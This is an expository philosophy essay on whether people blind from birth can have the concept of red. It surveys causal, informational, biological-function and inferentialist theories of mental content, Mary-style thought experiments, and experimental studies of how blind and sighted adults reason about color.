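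Fodor objected that learning cannot settle a concept's content. Suppose that just after her last lesson, the child sees an orange block in dim light and thinks it is red. Intuitively, she is mistaken. But she would have had the same thought if she had seen the block during the lesson, so we could equally say that she learned a concept of things that are either red, or orange and dimly lit. In that case, she is right about the block. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls this the disjunction problem, because there always seems to be a disjunctive ("either-or") content that would make the mistaken thought true. Appealing to the teacher's intention to teach her red does not solve the problem, because that intention has a content of its own, and the theory was supposed to explain content without presupposing any.

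Dennis Stampe, an early causal theorist, suggested that only the causes that operate under normal conditions matter to a concept's content. Orange blocks do not cause RED in good light, so they would not be part of its content. But it is unclear why RED would then be a concept of red rather than of red-in-good-light, or why its content in good light should also be its content in the dark.

### Asymmetric dependence

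Fodor's own solution does without both lessons and normal conditions. It relies on the idea that mistakes depend on correct applications in a way that correct applications do not depend on mistakes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the theory, RED is a concept of red if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law that red things cause occurrences of RED.
2. If things that are not red also cause occurrences of RED, they do so only because red things do, and not the other way round.
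3. This dependence holds at each moment and is not just a matter of history.

To apply the second condition, we imagine breaking one connection and ask whether the other would survive. If red things stopped causing RED, orange blocks in dim light would stop too, since they cause it only when people mistake them for red things. But if people became better at recognizing orange in dim light, red things would still cause RED. The connection between orange blocks and RED depends on the one between red things and RED, but not the reverse, so orange blocks are not part of the concept's content. The question about fire engines isn't part of it either, because it brings RED to mind only in people whose RED is already connected to red things.

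The third condition excludes cases like that of Pavlov's dogs, in which a bell came to cause salivation because food already did. Salivation is not a thought about food. If food suddenly stopped making a trained dog salivate, the bell might still do so for a while. The condition requires that breaking the link between red things and RED would break the other links to RED at once.

Some causes of RED do not seem to depend on red things. The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected that a well-placed electrode could presumably trigger the relevant brain state whether or not red things also do. Fodor could restrict the second condition to causes that work through the thinker's senses and reasoning, but he would then have to say what reasoning is without mentioning content.

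A more basic objection is that the theory doesn't explain why the dependence runs in one direction, with orange blocks affecting the brain only because red things do. The natural answer, that RED means red and people mistake orange blocks for red ones, assumes the content that the theory is meant to explain. The similar light that both send to the eye can't explain the direction either, because similarity is symmetric. The encyclopedia's example is jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people once could not tell apart and called "jade". If either mineral had stopped causing the concept, the other would have stopped too, so neither depends asymmetrically on the other.

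A red wall in daylight and a white wall under a red lamp present the same difficulty if they send the same light to the eye and nothing else in view distinguishes them. If the perceiver switches off the lamp, she will take back her judgment that the white wall is red, but no such check will make her take back her judgment about the red wall. Her readiness to correct herself may make the dependence run one way. Fodor can accept this, because he allows inferences to maintain the link without being part of the concept's content. But it suggests that a creature that never corrected itself might not satisfy his second condition.

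### Content from biological function

Ruth Millikan bases content on the kind of function that natural selection gives to a heart. A heart that fails still has the function of pumping blood, because earlier hearts helped their owners survive by doing so. Similarly, if a mental state has the function of registering red but occurs when someone sees an orange block, it has failed to perform that function, and the thought is false. For Millikan, the function depends on how the rest of the organism uses the state. The state represents whatever condition must hold for the systems that use it to succeed in the way they historically did.

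Suppose a visual state led some of our ancestors to pick red fruit, and those who had it ate better and left more offspring. Did the state represent the fruit as red or as ripe? Ripeness made the fruit worth eating, and redness was only a sign of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar dispute about an imaginary population of rabbits that freeze when certain neurons detect dogs. A skeptic says the neurons may represent only things that look like dogs. Millikan replies that dogs eat rabbits and their look-alikes don't. The skeptic can then say that the neurons represent a kind of predator, not dogs as such. Applied to fruit, this emphasis on what matters to the animal suggests that the state represents ripeness rather than color.

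Fodor also doubts that natural selection shapes the brain finely enough to give individual concepts their functions. This doubt is more serious for CAR or SKYSCRAPER than for RED, because our ancestors encountered red fruit but not cars or skyscrapers.

### The tomato or the retina

When someone looks at a tomato, light from it reaches the retina, the layer of light-sensitive cells at the back of the eye, and signals from there lead to the thought that the tomato is red. The retinal state is a more immediate cause of the concept RED than the tomato is, so a causal theory must explain why RED is not a concept of the retinal state.

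Asymmetric dependence seems to give the wrong answer here. Suppose, unrealistically, that red surfaces always produce the same retinal state, which causes RED. If the retinal state stopped causing RED, tomatoes would stop causing it too. But if tomatoes stopped causing RED because they came to look different, the retinal state would still cause it whenever it occurred. The connection between tomatoes and RED therefore depends on the connection between the retinal state and RED, but not the reverse.

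Red surfaces produce many different retinal states. A tomato sends different light to the eye at noon and at dusk, but people may judge it to be red both times. Dretske points out that indefinitely many sensory inputs can lead to the same judgment while sharing no physical property, only the information they carry. An occurrence of RED could then indicate that the surface is red without indicating which retinal state led to it. A critic will answer that it still indicates that one of a long list of retinal states occurred, which is the disjunction problem again.

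This variety also creates a problem for Fodor. If many retinal states each cause RED, breaking one of these connections still lets tomatoes cause RED through the others. Changing how tomatoes look, so that they no longer cause RED, leaves all the retinal connections intact. There is then no basic connection on which the rest depend, so by Fodor's conditions RED has no content.

Millikan has a simpler explanation of why a color state represents something outside the body rather than the retina. Animals need to find fruit and have no use for facts about their own retinas, so the systems that use the state succeed because of how things are outside the body. Carruthers also uses this problem to argue that content depends partly on how the mind uses a state.

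### Thinking about red as such

Horsey (2006), in *The Content and Acquisition of Lexical Concepts*, describes Fodor's informational atomism as a combination of two theses. Informational semantics is the thesis that a concept's content consists entirely in lawful relations between mind and world. Conceptual atomism is the thesis that the concepts we express with single words have no internal structure, so RED does not contain COLORED in the way that RED BLOCK contains BLOCK.

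Fodor, in *Having Concepts*, claims that having a concept is just being able to think about the things it applies to "as such", and that no particular inference is required. Someone who thinks about Granny's favorite animals is thinking about dogs, if dogs are her favorite, but may not have the concept DOG. Similarly, a person who can think of red only as the color of ripe tomatoes can't think about red as such. McGinn, in *Fodor on Concept Possession*, quotes a passage in which Fodor applies the same account to TABLE and PRIME NUMBER.

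Fodor's opponents treat concepts as abilities, and the most tempting candidate for RED is the ability to sort red things from others. Fodor notes that on this view, a color-blind person plausibly cannot have RED. A blind person would then lack it too, at least if the sorting has to be done by sight.

One of Fodor's arguments against a sorting requirement concerns how concepts combine. Nobody can recognize every blue thing in every light, so the requirement must be limited to good examples under favorable conditions. But conditions that are favorable for each of two concepts may not be favorable for their combination. Fodor's example is an invented bird, the night-flying bluebird. Blue things are easiest to recognize in broad daylight and night-fliers at night, so someone good at recognizing both may be unable to recognize night-flying bluebirds. Yet anyone who has the simpler concepts can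 think about such birds. A defender of the requirement could reply that it applies only to basic concepts like BLUE, and that having a complex concept just takes having its parts and being able to combine them.

Fodor also argues that the requirement is circular. If dogs bark and nothing else does, someone who has only the concept BARKER can separate the dogs from the other animals. To show that she has DOG, she must sort the animals according to whether they are dogs, and she can do this only if she already has DOG. So sorting cannot explain what it is to have a concept. Still, everyone who has RED might be able to sort red things, because an ability that presupposes a concept could always accompany it.

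If content is just a lawful link, two mental symbols with the same link have the same content. WATER and H2O, for example, are linked to the same substance. According to Horsey, Fodor accepts that their content is the same and counts WATER and H2O as different concepts because the symbols are different. A blind adult and a sighted adult whose symbols each had the right link to red would therefore have thoughts with the same content, even if their symbols and associated beliefs were very different.

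An atomist must also explain how anyone acquires RED. On a traditional view, we learn concepts by testing hypotheses. A child might learn BACHELOR by testing whether something is a bachelor if and only if it is an unmarried man. But if RED has no simpler parts, the only hypothesis is that something is red if and only if it is red, and no one could test this without already having RED. Fodor once concluded that nearly all concepts expressed by single words are innate and that experience merely triggers them, though he later retreated from this view. If experience does only trigger RED, the trigger need not be the sight of red things, and hearing people talk about color might also trigger it.

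### Asking someone else

*Informational atomism versus inferential role semantics* (1999) explains that Fodor distinguishes the conditions under which a concept applies from the conditions under which a person can confirm that it applies. Blindness changes how someone can confirm that a shirt is red, but it doesn't change what would make her thought true. Blindness affects whether she has the concept RED only if it prevents the lawful link between the concept and the color.

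Fodor allows the link to run through instruments, theories and other people. A physicist's thoughts about protons depend on protons through detectors and a good deal of theory, but they are still about protons. *Disagreement and Deference* (2003) discusses Hilary Putnam's example of people who cannot tell an elm from a beech but can defer to those who can. For Fodor, experts can also serve as instruments, so people can make their thoughts about elms depend on elms by deferring to a botanist.

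Dretske's definition also allows speech to carry information. Dretske says that if someone tells you there is coffee in a cup, the sound carries that information. A photograph would also show roughly how much coffee there is and what shape the cup is. Likewise, a blind adult who hears "the shirt is red" can get the information that it is red without learning which shade.

But the speaker has to be reliable enough. Suppose that a blind adult asks a helper about 100 objects, of which 20 are red. The helper answers "red" or "not red" and is right 95 percent of the time, both about red objects and about the others. He therefore says "red" of 19 of the 20 red objects and, by mistake, of 4 of the other 80. When he says "red", the probability that the object is red is

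0.19 / (0.19 + 0.04) = 0.19 / 0.23 ≈ 0.83.

Before she asked, the probability was 0.2, so his answer makes a large difference. But it doesn't raise the probability to 1, so by Dretske's definition his word "red" does not carry the information that the object is red.

A helper's answer can meet the definition even if he is less accurate overall. Imagine a more cautious helper who never says "red" of anything that isn't red but misses 6 of the 20 red objects. He is right about 94 objects, one fewer than the first helper. But whenever he says "red", the probability that the object is red is 1, so his answer carries the information that it is red.

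Dretske could disregard the first helper's mistakes, as he disregards the possibility that a voltmeter's spring will turn to putty, if they all happen in poor light. He could then treat good light as a channel condition, and the helper's answers in good light would carry the information. But if the mistakes happen at random in ordinary conditions, he cannot disregard them, because about one answer in 20 is wrong.

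Suppes, in *Probability and information*, argues that Dretske should give up the requirement instead. Counters in physics experiments miss some particles and register others that are not there, but it would be absurd to say that such experiments convey no information. Suppes accepts that information decays as it passes from one source to another, because real copying introduces errors. On his view, the helper gives the blind adult partial information, and a friend to whom she repeats the answer may get a little less. This view fits the ordinary use of "information" better than Dretske's definition does, but it does not answer Dretske's point about knowledge. With 94 red balls in the bag, the probability of red was higher than 0.83, but that was still not enough for anyone to know that the ball was red.

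However, a person can have a concept without always knowing whether it applies. For Dretske, having a concept depends on the information that shaped it during learning. A blind child hears about colors from many people, who are often looking at familiar things in good light. Some of their remarks may meet even Dretske's standard for carrying information.

Fodor's conditions set no minimum probability. If the helper mistakes a brown shirt for a red one and says "red", the shirt makes the blind adult think RED only because "red" is his word for red things and she takes it that way. If red shirts stopped having this effect, brown ones would stop too, but red shirts would still have it if the helper became better at recognizing brown. So a helper who is right 95 percent of the time can support a lawful link, and perhaps a much less accurate helper could too.

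The helper's judgment comes between the shirt and the blind adult's thought. If all her helpers began to call green things "red", her RED thoughts would follow their judgments and not the color. So perhaps her concept is of whatever sighted people judge to be red, rather than of red itself. This argument has the same structure as the earlier one about the retina, so a causal theorist who can't answer it for blind people can't answer the retina argument for sighted people either.

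Having several sources also helps her, much as the variety of retinal states seems to help a sighted person. If she uses a device that measures reflected light as well as asking people, and would stop trusting a helper who kept disagreeing with it, her thoughts do not simply follow any one person's judgment. A blind person who relied on a single helper and never checked his answers would have a weaker claim to be thinking about red itself.

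### Links that have never been used

A law covers what would happen as well as what does happen, so a person might have a lawful link to red even if no particular red thing had ever affected her thoughts. A blind adult might have learned about colors only from general remarks like "blood is red" and never have asked about the color of a particular object. If someone told her that a shirt was red, she would believe it. Is that disposition enough for a lawful link to red?

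One version of Fodor's theory implies that it isn't, because it also requires that red things have actually caused some occurrences of the concept. The philosopher Jesse Prinz requires an actual cause too. As Artiga (2012) explains, Prinz thinks a concept has X as its content only if it covaries lawfully with X and X was its "incipient cause", the thing that first gave rise to it. This helps with jadeite and nephrite, because if jadeite gave rise to someone's concept, the concept is about jadeite, even though both minerals can now trigger it.

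Prinz's requirement gives a less clear answer about the blind adult. Her concept came partly from the remark that blood is red, which the speaker could make because he, or someone he learned from, had seen blood. Whether red was the incipient cause of her concept depends on how far back we may trace this chain.

A theory that doesn't require actual causation must still exclude merely possible links. A newborn could grow up to think RED in response to red things, but she does not have the concept yet. The counterfactual must be true of the thinker as she is now. A smoke alarm that has never been near smoke is already connected to smoke in the relevant way, but a box of parts that someone could build into an alarm is not. The blind adult resembles the alarm, because she already has a concept that she would apply on hearing the answer. A text-only language model that someone could connect to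 a camera looks more like the box of parts, unless text has already linked it to colors.

However, the blind adult's link is not purely counterfactual, because it depends on links that other people have actually used. If nobody had ever applied "red" to red things, being told that the shirt was red would not connect her thoughts with its color. Her case therefore doesn't show that a community could have RED if no one in it had ever encountered anything red.

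### Brandom's parrot

Brandom describes a parrot trained to say "that's red" when it sees something red. Its response can be as reliable as the helper's, and the connection supports counterfactuals, since the parrot would have kept quiet if the ball had been green. Yet the parrot doesn't seem to think that the ball is red. Brandom's explanation is that it cannot treat its response as a reason for anything, such as concluding that the ball is colored or rejecting the claim that it is green. If he is right, a lawful link is not enough for having the concept RED.

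Dretske could reply by appealing to his distinction between having a concept and merely receiving information. A computer that passed along all the information it received would be "merely a sophisticated transducer" (a device that converts one kind of signal into another). To recognize something as red, a system must discard information about its size, shape and position and respond to red things in a uniform way. This requirement does not clearly exclude the parrot, which may say "that's red" of balls, ribbons and apples alike. But Dretske also says that beliefs, together with desires and fears, help to determine behavior. If the parrot's state leads only to a squawk, it may not be a belief. But then having a concept depends partly on what a state leads to, not only on what causes it.

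Fodor can agree that the parrot lacks RED without accepting Brandom's explanation. His theory gives content to mental symbols, which are parts of thoughts, and a squawk is not a mental symbol. Fodor holds that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A parrot with one trained response may have no symbols that combine in this way, and so may be unable to think about red as such. Its response might also fail the second condition of asymmetric dependence. A white ball under a red lamp would trigger the squawk just as a red ball does, and since the parrot never checks or corrects its responses, it is hard to see why the first connection should depend on the second.

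Brandom could ask what makes a mental symbol part of a thought, if not its role in reasoning. According to Horsey, Fodor holds that thinking is computation, in which mental representations cause one another in ways that respect their content. Fodor can therefore accept that every concept takes part in some reasoning, while denying that having RED requires any particular inference, such as the one from "red" to "colored".

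A better test of their disagreement would be a creature that thinks and reasons, and has a symbol that red things lawfully cause, but does not accept that red things are colored or that they are not green. Fodor's theory implies that this creature has RED and is badly mistaken about red, whereas an inferentialist would say that it has some other concept or none. It is hard to say who is right, partly because the creature is hard to imagine. If it accepted that a ball was both red and green all over, it could not use evidence that the ball was green to correct a mistaken judgment that it was red, so its symbol might not stay linked to red for long. A blind adult who can ask about colors doesn't settle the disagreement, because she has both the inferences and a link.

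## Color concepts said to require having seen color

A blind adult who draws the right inferences about red, and who can find out the color of a shirt by asking, meets the requirements that several of these theories set for having the concept of red. Many philosophers think there are still thoughts about red that she cannot have. They claim that experience is the only source of certain concepts of simple sensory qualities, such as red and pain. Few of them defend Locke's broader view that all the materials of thought come from experience. The philosopher Pär Sundström calls the narrower view limited concept empiricism in *Thought and experience*, a research plan published by Umeå University. He notes that Immanuel Kant accepted it while rejecting the broader view, and that philosophers have asserted it more often than they have carefully defended it.

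### Peacocke's condition for RED

Peacocke makes visual experience part of what it takes to have the concept RED. Ludwig (1994) explains in *Blueprint for a Science of Mind* that the possession conditions in Peacocke's *A Study of Concepts* all take the same form. An account of a concept F says that F is the one concept C such that, to possess C, a thinker must meet a certain condition. Fodor points out in *Unpacking a dog* (London Review of Books) that this would be trivial if the condition were simply that the thinker has C. The condition has to describe the thinker's grasp of the concept in other terms.

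For the concept AND, the condition is purely inferential. The thinker must find three kinds of inference compelling:

- from p and q to "p C q";
- from "p C q" to p;
- from "p C q" to q.

She must find them compelling because of their form, not because she has derived them from something else. Peacocke takes AND to stand for whatever truth function makes these inferences preserve truth. The first inference requires "p C q" to be true when both parts are true, and the other two require it to be false when either part is false. These requirements settle all four rows of the truth table, so AND gets its meaning without perception.

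The condition for RED requires that if a thinker's visual experience presents an object in a certain way, and she takes the circumstances to be normal, she is disposed to judge "that is C", where "that" picks out the object she sees. She bases this judgment on the experience, not on an inference from another thought. She must also be able to apply the concept to things she can't see, such as a tomato in a closed box. She must be disposed to judge that such an object is C if she takes it to have the physical property that makes objects look that way. This second judgment is an inference because it starts from a thought about the object, though the condition still picks out the property by the experiences it produces.

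If the "certain way" in which the experience presents the object is that the object looks red, the account explains RED by using RED. Smith, in *Peacocke on red and red′*, describes this as a dilemma, since we seem to need "looks red" to define "red" and "red" to define "looks red". In *Colour concepts and colour experience*, Peacocke responds by introducing a property called red′ ("red prime"), which belongs to the visual experience and not to the tomato. A child's experience can have this property even if she has no concept of it, so a philosopher can mention red′ in describing what the child must do to have RED.

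Peacocke's condition also rules out swapping red and green, which inferences between sentences did not. He assigns a concept the reference that makes the beliefs described in its possession condition true. If looking at a tomato disposes someone to judge "that is C", then C cannot refer to green, because the judgment would be false. Ludwig thinks this is slightly too strong, because an experience can be a good reason for a false belief. He suggests requiring only that the practice of forming such beliefs be rational.

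An adult blind from birth does not meet the condition, because she has no visual experiences that dispose her to judge that something is red. Gilbert Harman made a similar but weaker claim, that a blind person lacks the "full concept" of something's being red, which leaves room for a partial one.

Pautz (2021), in *Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory*, argues that anyone who is conscious of a red, round thing must be at least disposed to believe that such a thing is there. On a theory like Fodor's, he says, this connection could fail as easily as the one between a fire and a fire alarm. Pautz's claim does not show, as a defender of Peacocke might argue, that neither color experience nor color belief could be what it is without the other. It covers only people who have the experience, so it doesn't follow that people who have never had it cannot have the belief.

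### Campbell on knowing what "red" refers to

John Campbell thinks we need experience to know what we are referring to. Ivanov (2016), in *Observational Concepts and Experience*, explains Campbell's argument for visual demonstratives, such as "that cup". In an idealized version of blindsight, a woman's visual system gives her accurate information about a cup, so she can point to it, reach for it and follow it as it moves, but she has no visual experience of it. In one sense, she would have no idea what she was pointing to. Someone who consciously sees the cup does know, and Campbell thinks the ordinary understanding of "that cup" depends on this knowledge.

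Campbell makes a related claim about colors. He thinks the experience that matters is conscious attention to an object's color as an aspect of the object that someone could change directly. For example, a person looking at a door can attend to its color as something she could change with a coat of paint without changing its shape.

To apply the blindsight argument to color, suppose that someone has no experience of color, but the word "red" simply comes to her mind whenever she faces something red, and she knows everything that follows from a thing's being red. If Campbell is right, she still does not know which property she is talking about.

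This case is less convincing than the case of the cup. Unlike the owner of Brandom's gleeb tester, this woman can infer a great deal. Asked which color she meant, she could reply that it is the color of blood, lies between orange and purple, and is darker than pink. Campbell has to say that this is not the right kind of knowledge. But a physicist knows what protons are without having seen one, so Campbell also needs a reason to treat colors differently. He might say that people first learn about colors by observing them and about protons through theory. That is true of sighted people, but the dispute is about whether it must be true of everyone.

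Campbell's view also requires experience to be more basic than concepts. Some philosophers, including John McDowell, hold that seeing a tomato as red already involves using the concept RED. Campbell objects that seeing would then be just one of many ways of using the concept, no more fundamental than reading about tomatoes in a newspaper. So he must explain how an experience can show a color to someone who does not yet have a concept of it. Ivanov agrees that experience gives people knowledge they need for color concepts, but argues that this knowledge is an ability to work out by reflection what kind of property the color is, not just acquaintance with it. If he is right, Campbell's defenders would also have to explain why a blind person could not gain that ability from a good enough teacher.

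### Recognitional and phenomenal concepts

A concept is recognitional if its owner can apply it directly on the basis of perceiving or undergoing an instance. *Phenomenal concepts and higher-order experiences*, by Carruthers, mainly concerns recognitional concepts of experiences, but its definition also covers concepts of colors. Carruthers calls a concept purely recognitional if having it requires no other concept or belief. A sighted person's RED is recognitional because she can apply it just by looking, but it is not purely recognitional if having it also requires her to be ready to infer that red things are colored. A blind adult whose device announces "red" hears the word but does not perceive the color, so her concept is not recognitional.

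Some color thoughts clearly depend on seeing. Ivanov discusses an example from Joseph Levine in which a man deciding how to paint his house drives past another house and thinks "that's the color I want". He may have no name for the shade. After dark, when he can see only the outline of that house, he could still think about "the color of that house", but this is a different thought. He may not be able to recognize the exact shade in the paint shop, since people distinguish shades more finely side by side than from memory. A blind adult who touched the wall of the house could think about its color, but not in the way the driver does. However, the driver's concept of the shade lasts only while he is looking at it or remembers it well, whereas people keep RED for life and apply it to many shades.

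A phenomenal concept is a concept of an experience in terms of what it is like to have it. In *There Are No Phenomenal Concepts*, Ball (2009) thinks all defenders of such concepts must accept the criterion that, under normal circumstances, a human being can have the concept only if she has had the experience. He leaves open whether the concept refers to a property of experiences or of things like tomatoes, because defenders disagree.

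The standard example is Mary, a scientist imagined by Frank Jackson. She has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room and has learned everything that books, lectures and black-and-white television can teach about color and color vision. Jackson used her to argue that some facts are not physical, but one can ask what she lacks without accepting his conclusion. Papineau holds that when she leaves the room and sees a red rose, she gains a phenomenal concept of the experience, even if she does not know that people call it an experience of red.

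A variation by Martine Nida-Rümelin helps show why a missing concept might be the explanation. Marianna leaves a similar room but first enters another with unlabeled splashes of colored paint on the walls. She can attend to what it is like to see one of the splashes and wonder whether this is what it is like to see red. Mary cannot wonder about this, because she has never had the experience. If so, there is a question that Mary can't yet ask, rather than one that she understands but can't answer.

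### A claim about all thinkers or about human beings

The Umeå University plan describes at least two versions of limited concept empiricism. Both hold that people who have experienced some sensory quality, such as red, sometimes use a particular concept of it. The unqualified version adds that any possible thinker who uses this concept is experiencing the quality or has experienced it before. The anthropological version limits this claim to thinkers who conform to the laws of human psychology. Sundström compares the anthropological version to the claim that nobody can pass for a competent speaker of Japanese without some contact with the language. This is true of actual people, and would still be true if their lives had gone differently, but a freak accident could in principle give a person's brain the right structure without it.

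Both versions allow that a blind person can have a concept of red, provided that there can be several concepts of the same color. If there could be only one, someone who had never experienced red could not think about it at all. Most defenders therefore distinguish concepts by something like Peacocke's test.

The claim also needs to allow for David Hume's observation that someone who has seen many shades of blue could probably form an idea of one she has missed. Sundström suggests restricting the claim to six simple colors: red, yellow, green, blue, black and white. Other shades are perceptual mixtures of these, so a person could form a concept of light blue from her concepts of blue and white. By the same reasoning, someone who had seen red and yellow could form a concept of orange without having seen it, but nobody could form the relevant concept of red from the other five.

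Sundström doubts all four arguments he finds for limited concept empiricism. One depends on the idea that people sometimes think about red by picturing it, and that some thoughts are possible only in this way. In *On imagism about phenomenal thought*, Sundström (2011) replies that while looking at an off-white document, he can think that the light blue of his computer desktop is pretty, without experiencing light blue. A person can also picture red and then, a moment later, think about it without picturing it, and it may be immediately clear to her that both thoughts are about the same color. In that case, she could not rationally accept one thought and doubt the other, so Peacocke's test gives no reason to say that they contain different concepts.

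A more promising argument applies the same test to someone like Mary. When she first sees a sheet of red paper, she can form a concept, R, of its color. She knows that the paper is R but may doubt that it is red, so R is not the concept RED that she had in her room. Similar reasoning seems to distinguish R from every other concept she had there.

Sundström replies that Mary may know enough to identify the color. At dusk, for example, red is harder to distinguish from black than from white, while the reverse is true of yellow. Mary could reason that the paper looks as if it would be hard to distinguish from black at dusk, and conclude that it is not yellow. But someone seeing a color for the first time may not be able to tell how it will look at dusk, since people seem to learn this by seeing colors. She could wait until evening and check, and enough facts of this kind might eventually identify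 the color. Even then, her need to reason it out may suggest that she has two concepts. Someone who works out from evidence that table salt is sodium chloride has not shown that TABLE SALT and SODIUM CHLORIDE are the same concept. Sundström accepts that the result depends partly on how finely we distinguish concepts, and he thinks this argument might support the anthropological version.

The third argument is that a missing concept best explains Mary's disadvantage. Sundström attributes the disadvantage to differences in ability instead. Someone who has learned all she can about red without seeing it would be worse at picturing it, slower and less reliable at recalling facts about it, and less skilled at using those facts to find red things. She might also not know many small facts about how red looks in different conditions, because there are too many to teach. But she could think each of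 them, so her disadvantage can be explained without supposing that there are thoughts she cannot have.

The last argument is that only experience could enable someone to think about red as it appears in experience. Sundström is unconvinced because, on this argument, color seems no different from other observable things. Someone who has read a lot about a city but never visited will recognize its streets less easily than a resident, yet it would be odd to conclude that she lacks a concept of it.

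### Getting the concept without the experience

Suppose that while Mary is still in her room, surgeons put her brain into exactly the state it would be in if she had grown up seeing colors. When she comes out, she can name colors on sight and describe their similarities as well as anyone. If Remodelled Mary (the name used in the Umeå University plan) has all the color concepts that sighted people have, the unqualified version of concept empiricism is false.

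Sundström does not think the case of Remodelled Mary refutes empiricism on its own. Donald Davidson argued that a copy of him would have no thoughts about his friends if it lacked the right connections with them. An empiricist could likewise say that Remodelled Mary cannot have the relevant thoughts about red because she has never experienced it. But the empiricist would need an independent reason to say this, and the arguments above do not supply one. Remodelled Mary can tell at first sight that the paper is red, so she has no doubt that could separate R from RED. We also cannot assume that she is at any disadvantage compared with sighted people, since the empiricist has to show that.

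How she came to be this way may matter. If the surgeons copied the brain state from people who had seen red, her concept has a causal history that leads back to red things, as the blind adult's does. If a lightning strike produced the state by chance, it has no such history. A theory like Dretske's, which traces a concept's content to learning, would then have trouble explaining what the new state is about, unless her earlier lessons provided its content. She meets Peacocke's condition in both cases, because it requires a disposition to judge that things are red on the basis of certain experiences, and she has that disposition before she has had any of them. Campbell's view seems to imply that she lacks the concept until an experience shows her what "red" refers to.

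Remodelled Mary may be able to have an experience of red without leaving the room. Sundström counts picturing a ripe tomato as an experience of red, and Mary can presumably picture one. Once she has, she satisfies even the unqualified version of the requirement, and only her earlier thoughts could be a counterexample to it. But an empiricist who gives this reply gives up the claim that the concept can come only from seeing.

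Many defenders of phenomenal concepts make room for such cases. Ball reports that Michael Tye allows that neurosurgery or a miracle could give someone a phenomenal concept, so he restricts his criterion to normal circumstances. The anthropological version allows the same exceptions. But if surgery can provide the concept, having seen red is only the usual way to acquire it, not part of what it is to have it. The blind adult's problem would then be that she lacks something Remodelled Mary shares with sighted people, such as an ability to recognize or picture red, rather than that she has never seen red.

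### One concept or two

A defender of concept empiricism can accept that people who have never seen color have RED and use it when they say that tomatoes are red. On one version of this reply, some speakers use "red" to express a second concept, which Ball writes as REDP and which only people who have seen red have. RED and REDP refer to the same thing, but Mary gains REDP only when she leaves her room.

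Ball rejects the second concept, partly because people can share a concept despite large differences in what they know. In an example from Tyler Burge, a man believes he has arthritis in his thigh. When his doctor tells him that arthritis affects only the joints, he accepts that he was wrong rather than saying he meant a different disease. So he had the concept ARTHRITIS all along. Similarly, some people call certain orange things red but accept correction. Ball concludes that Mary has the same concept of red as everyone else, with fewer images and memories attached to it.

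He also points out that after leaving the room, Mary could truly say, "I used to wonder what it's like to see red, but now I know." This suggests that her new knowledge involves the same concept she used when she was wondering. Moreover, if sighted people had both RED and REDP, they would have two thoughts whenever one seems to be enough, and nobody notices having two.

Another of his arguments is weaker. He says that if Mary gained REDP, she would learn a huge number of new things, including that what it is like to see red is not a number, and this would not surprise her. But anyone who gains a new concept can immediately use it to think many obvious thoughts, which may be new without being surprising.

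Marianna's case is harder for Ball to explain. She has RED from her lessons, but while looking at a red splash she can doubt that its color is red, so she seems to have two concepts of one color. Ball could say that the second is just THAT COLOR, which Mary could already apply to shades of gray in her room. To show that Marianna has gained REDP, his opponent needs a concept that she keeps after she looks away and that remains distinct from RED after someone tells her what the color is called. If she uses a single concept from then on, whether she sees the color or reads about it, then saying that Mary lacks REDP may be another way of saying that Mary can't recognize or picture red.

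The other version of the reply says this openly, and holds that Mary lacks only the abilities Sundström describes. To show that the two versions differ in more than wording, a defender of REDP should identify a thought that a blind person could not have, however much help she had with recognizing and remembering colors. Slower or less reliable answers about colors would not be enough, because the missing abilities already explain them. The difference would also be substantial if another theory needed REDP to do something that RED and the abilities could not. Higher-order thought theory might need it, if the thought that makes an experience of red conscious has to contain a concept that only people who have had the experience can possess.

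## Do people blind from birth have color concepts?

Experiments can show what people blind from birth infer about colors, how they order them, and whether they group things by color when nobody has mentioned color. Some theories of what it takes to have the concept RED require particular results from these experiments, while others are compatible with any results.

Most of the blind participants in this research have never seen anything, though a few can tell light from darkness. They learned what they know about colors from what other people say and write. Locke expected such a person to end up like the blind man who compared scarlet to the sound of a trumpet.

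### Which things share a color, and why

In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) asked 20 adults blind from birth and 19 sighted adults to name a common color for each of 54 kinds of object, such as strawberries, stop signs and books. Nearly all the sighted participants said that bananas are yellow, but only half of the blind participants did.

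The researchers also asked how likely two objects of the same kind were to have the same color, and here the groups gave similar answers. Both thought that two strawberries would probably match, as would two stop signs, whose color serves a purpose. Both were less confident about two books.

The blind participants could have answered from memory if they had heard that all stop signs are red. Kim and colleagues therefore asked everyone to imagine an unknown civilization on a remote island, with objects such as green gems that supply power and yellow devices that spray chemicals in the home. The participants guessed how likely it was that the next object of each kind would have the same color. Although nobody could have heard of these objects, both groups' answers followed the same pattern.

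Blind and sighted participants also explained colors similarly. Barratt (2021), in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, reports that about a third of each group said natural things just are that color, while a similar number described a process, such as photosynthesis making plants green. For objects like stop signs, about half of each group appealed to convention and a quarter to visibility. The groups differed more over objects whose color has no function: 64 percent of one group and 44 percent of the other appealed to somebody's taste.

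These results are strong evidence that blind people have the concept COLOR, but weaker evidence that they have the concept RED, because the same reasoning applies to every color. Someone who expects two gems of the same kind to be the same color will do so whether the gems are green or red. Even if blind people had mixed up red and green all their lives, they could have given the same answers about which things match in color.

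Two smaller studies test knowledge of particular colors more directly. Bedny and Kim, in *Redder reds, redder purples, but not redder blues*, asked 20 blind and 15 sighted adults how natural it sounds to call one object "redder" than another. Both groups found this most natural for two red mugs, less natural for a red mug and a purple one, and least natural for a red mug and a blue one. Answering this way requires knowing that purple is closer to red than blue is. Color similarity affected the sighted group's ratings more than the blind group's.

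Blueberries are white inside, but people call them blue. In *Why blueberries are blue*, Kim and Bedny studied how blind and sighted people choose a color word for an object with more than one color. They described invented objects that had one color outside and another inside, or one color by day and another by night, and asked 20 blind and 15 sighted adults to choose between the two color words. Both groups usually chose the outside color and the daytime color, but they switched to the nighttime color for objects meant to be used at night. So blind people know a good deal about the circumstances in which color words apply, even though they cannot check those circumstances by looking. For Brandom, knowing the circumstances in which a word applies is half of understanding it.

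Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colors various manufactured objects were likely to have (*Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, 2025). The 60 objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit candies and mild painkillers. In each pair, many colors help one object do its job but are irrelevant or distracting in the other. Both groups estimated more colors for the objects that benefit from them. The blind participants' estimates correlated with those of a sighted reference group at 0.59 on average, where 1 means they ranked the objects in the same order. The correlation for a second sighted group was 0.72.

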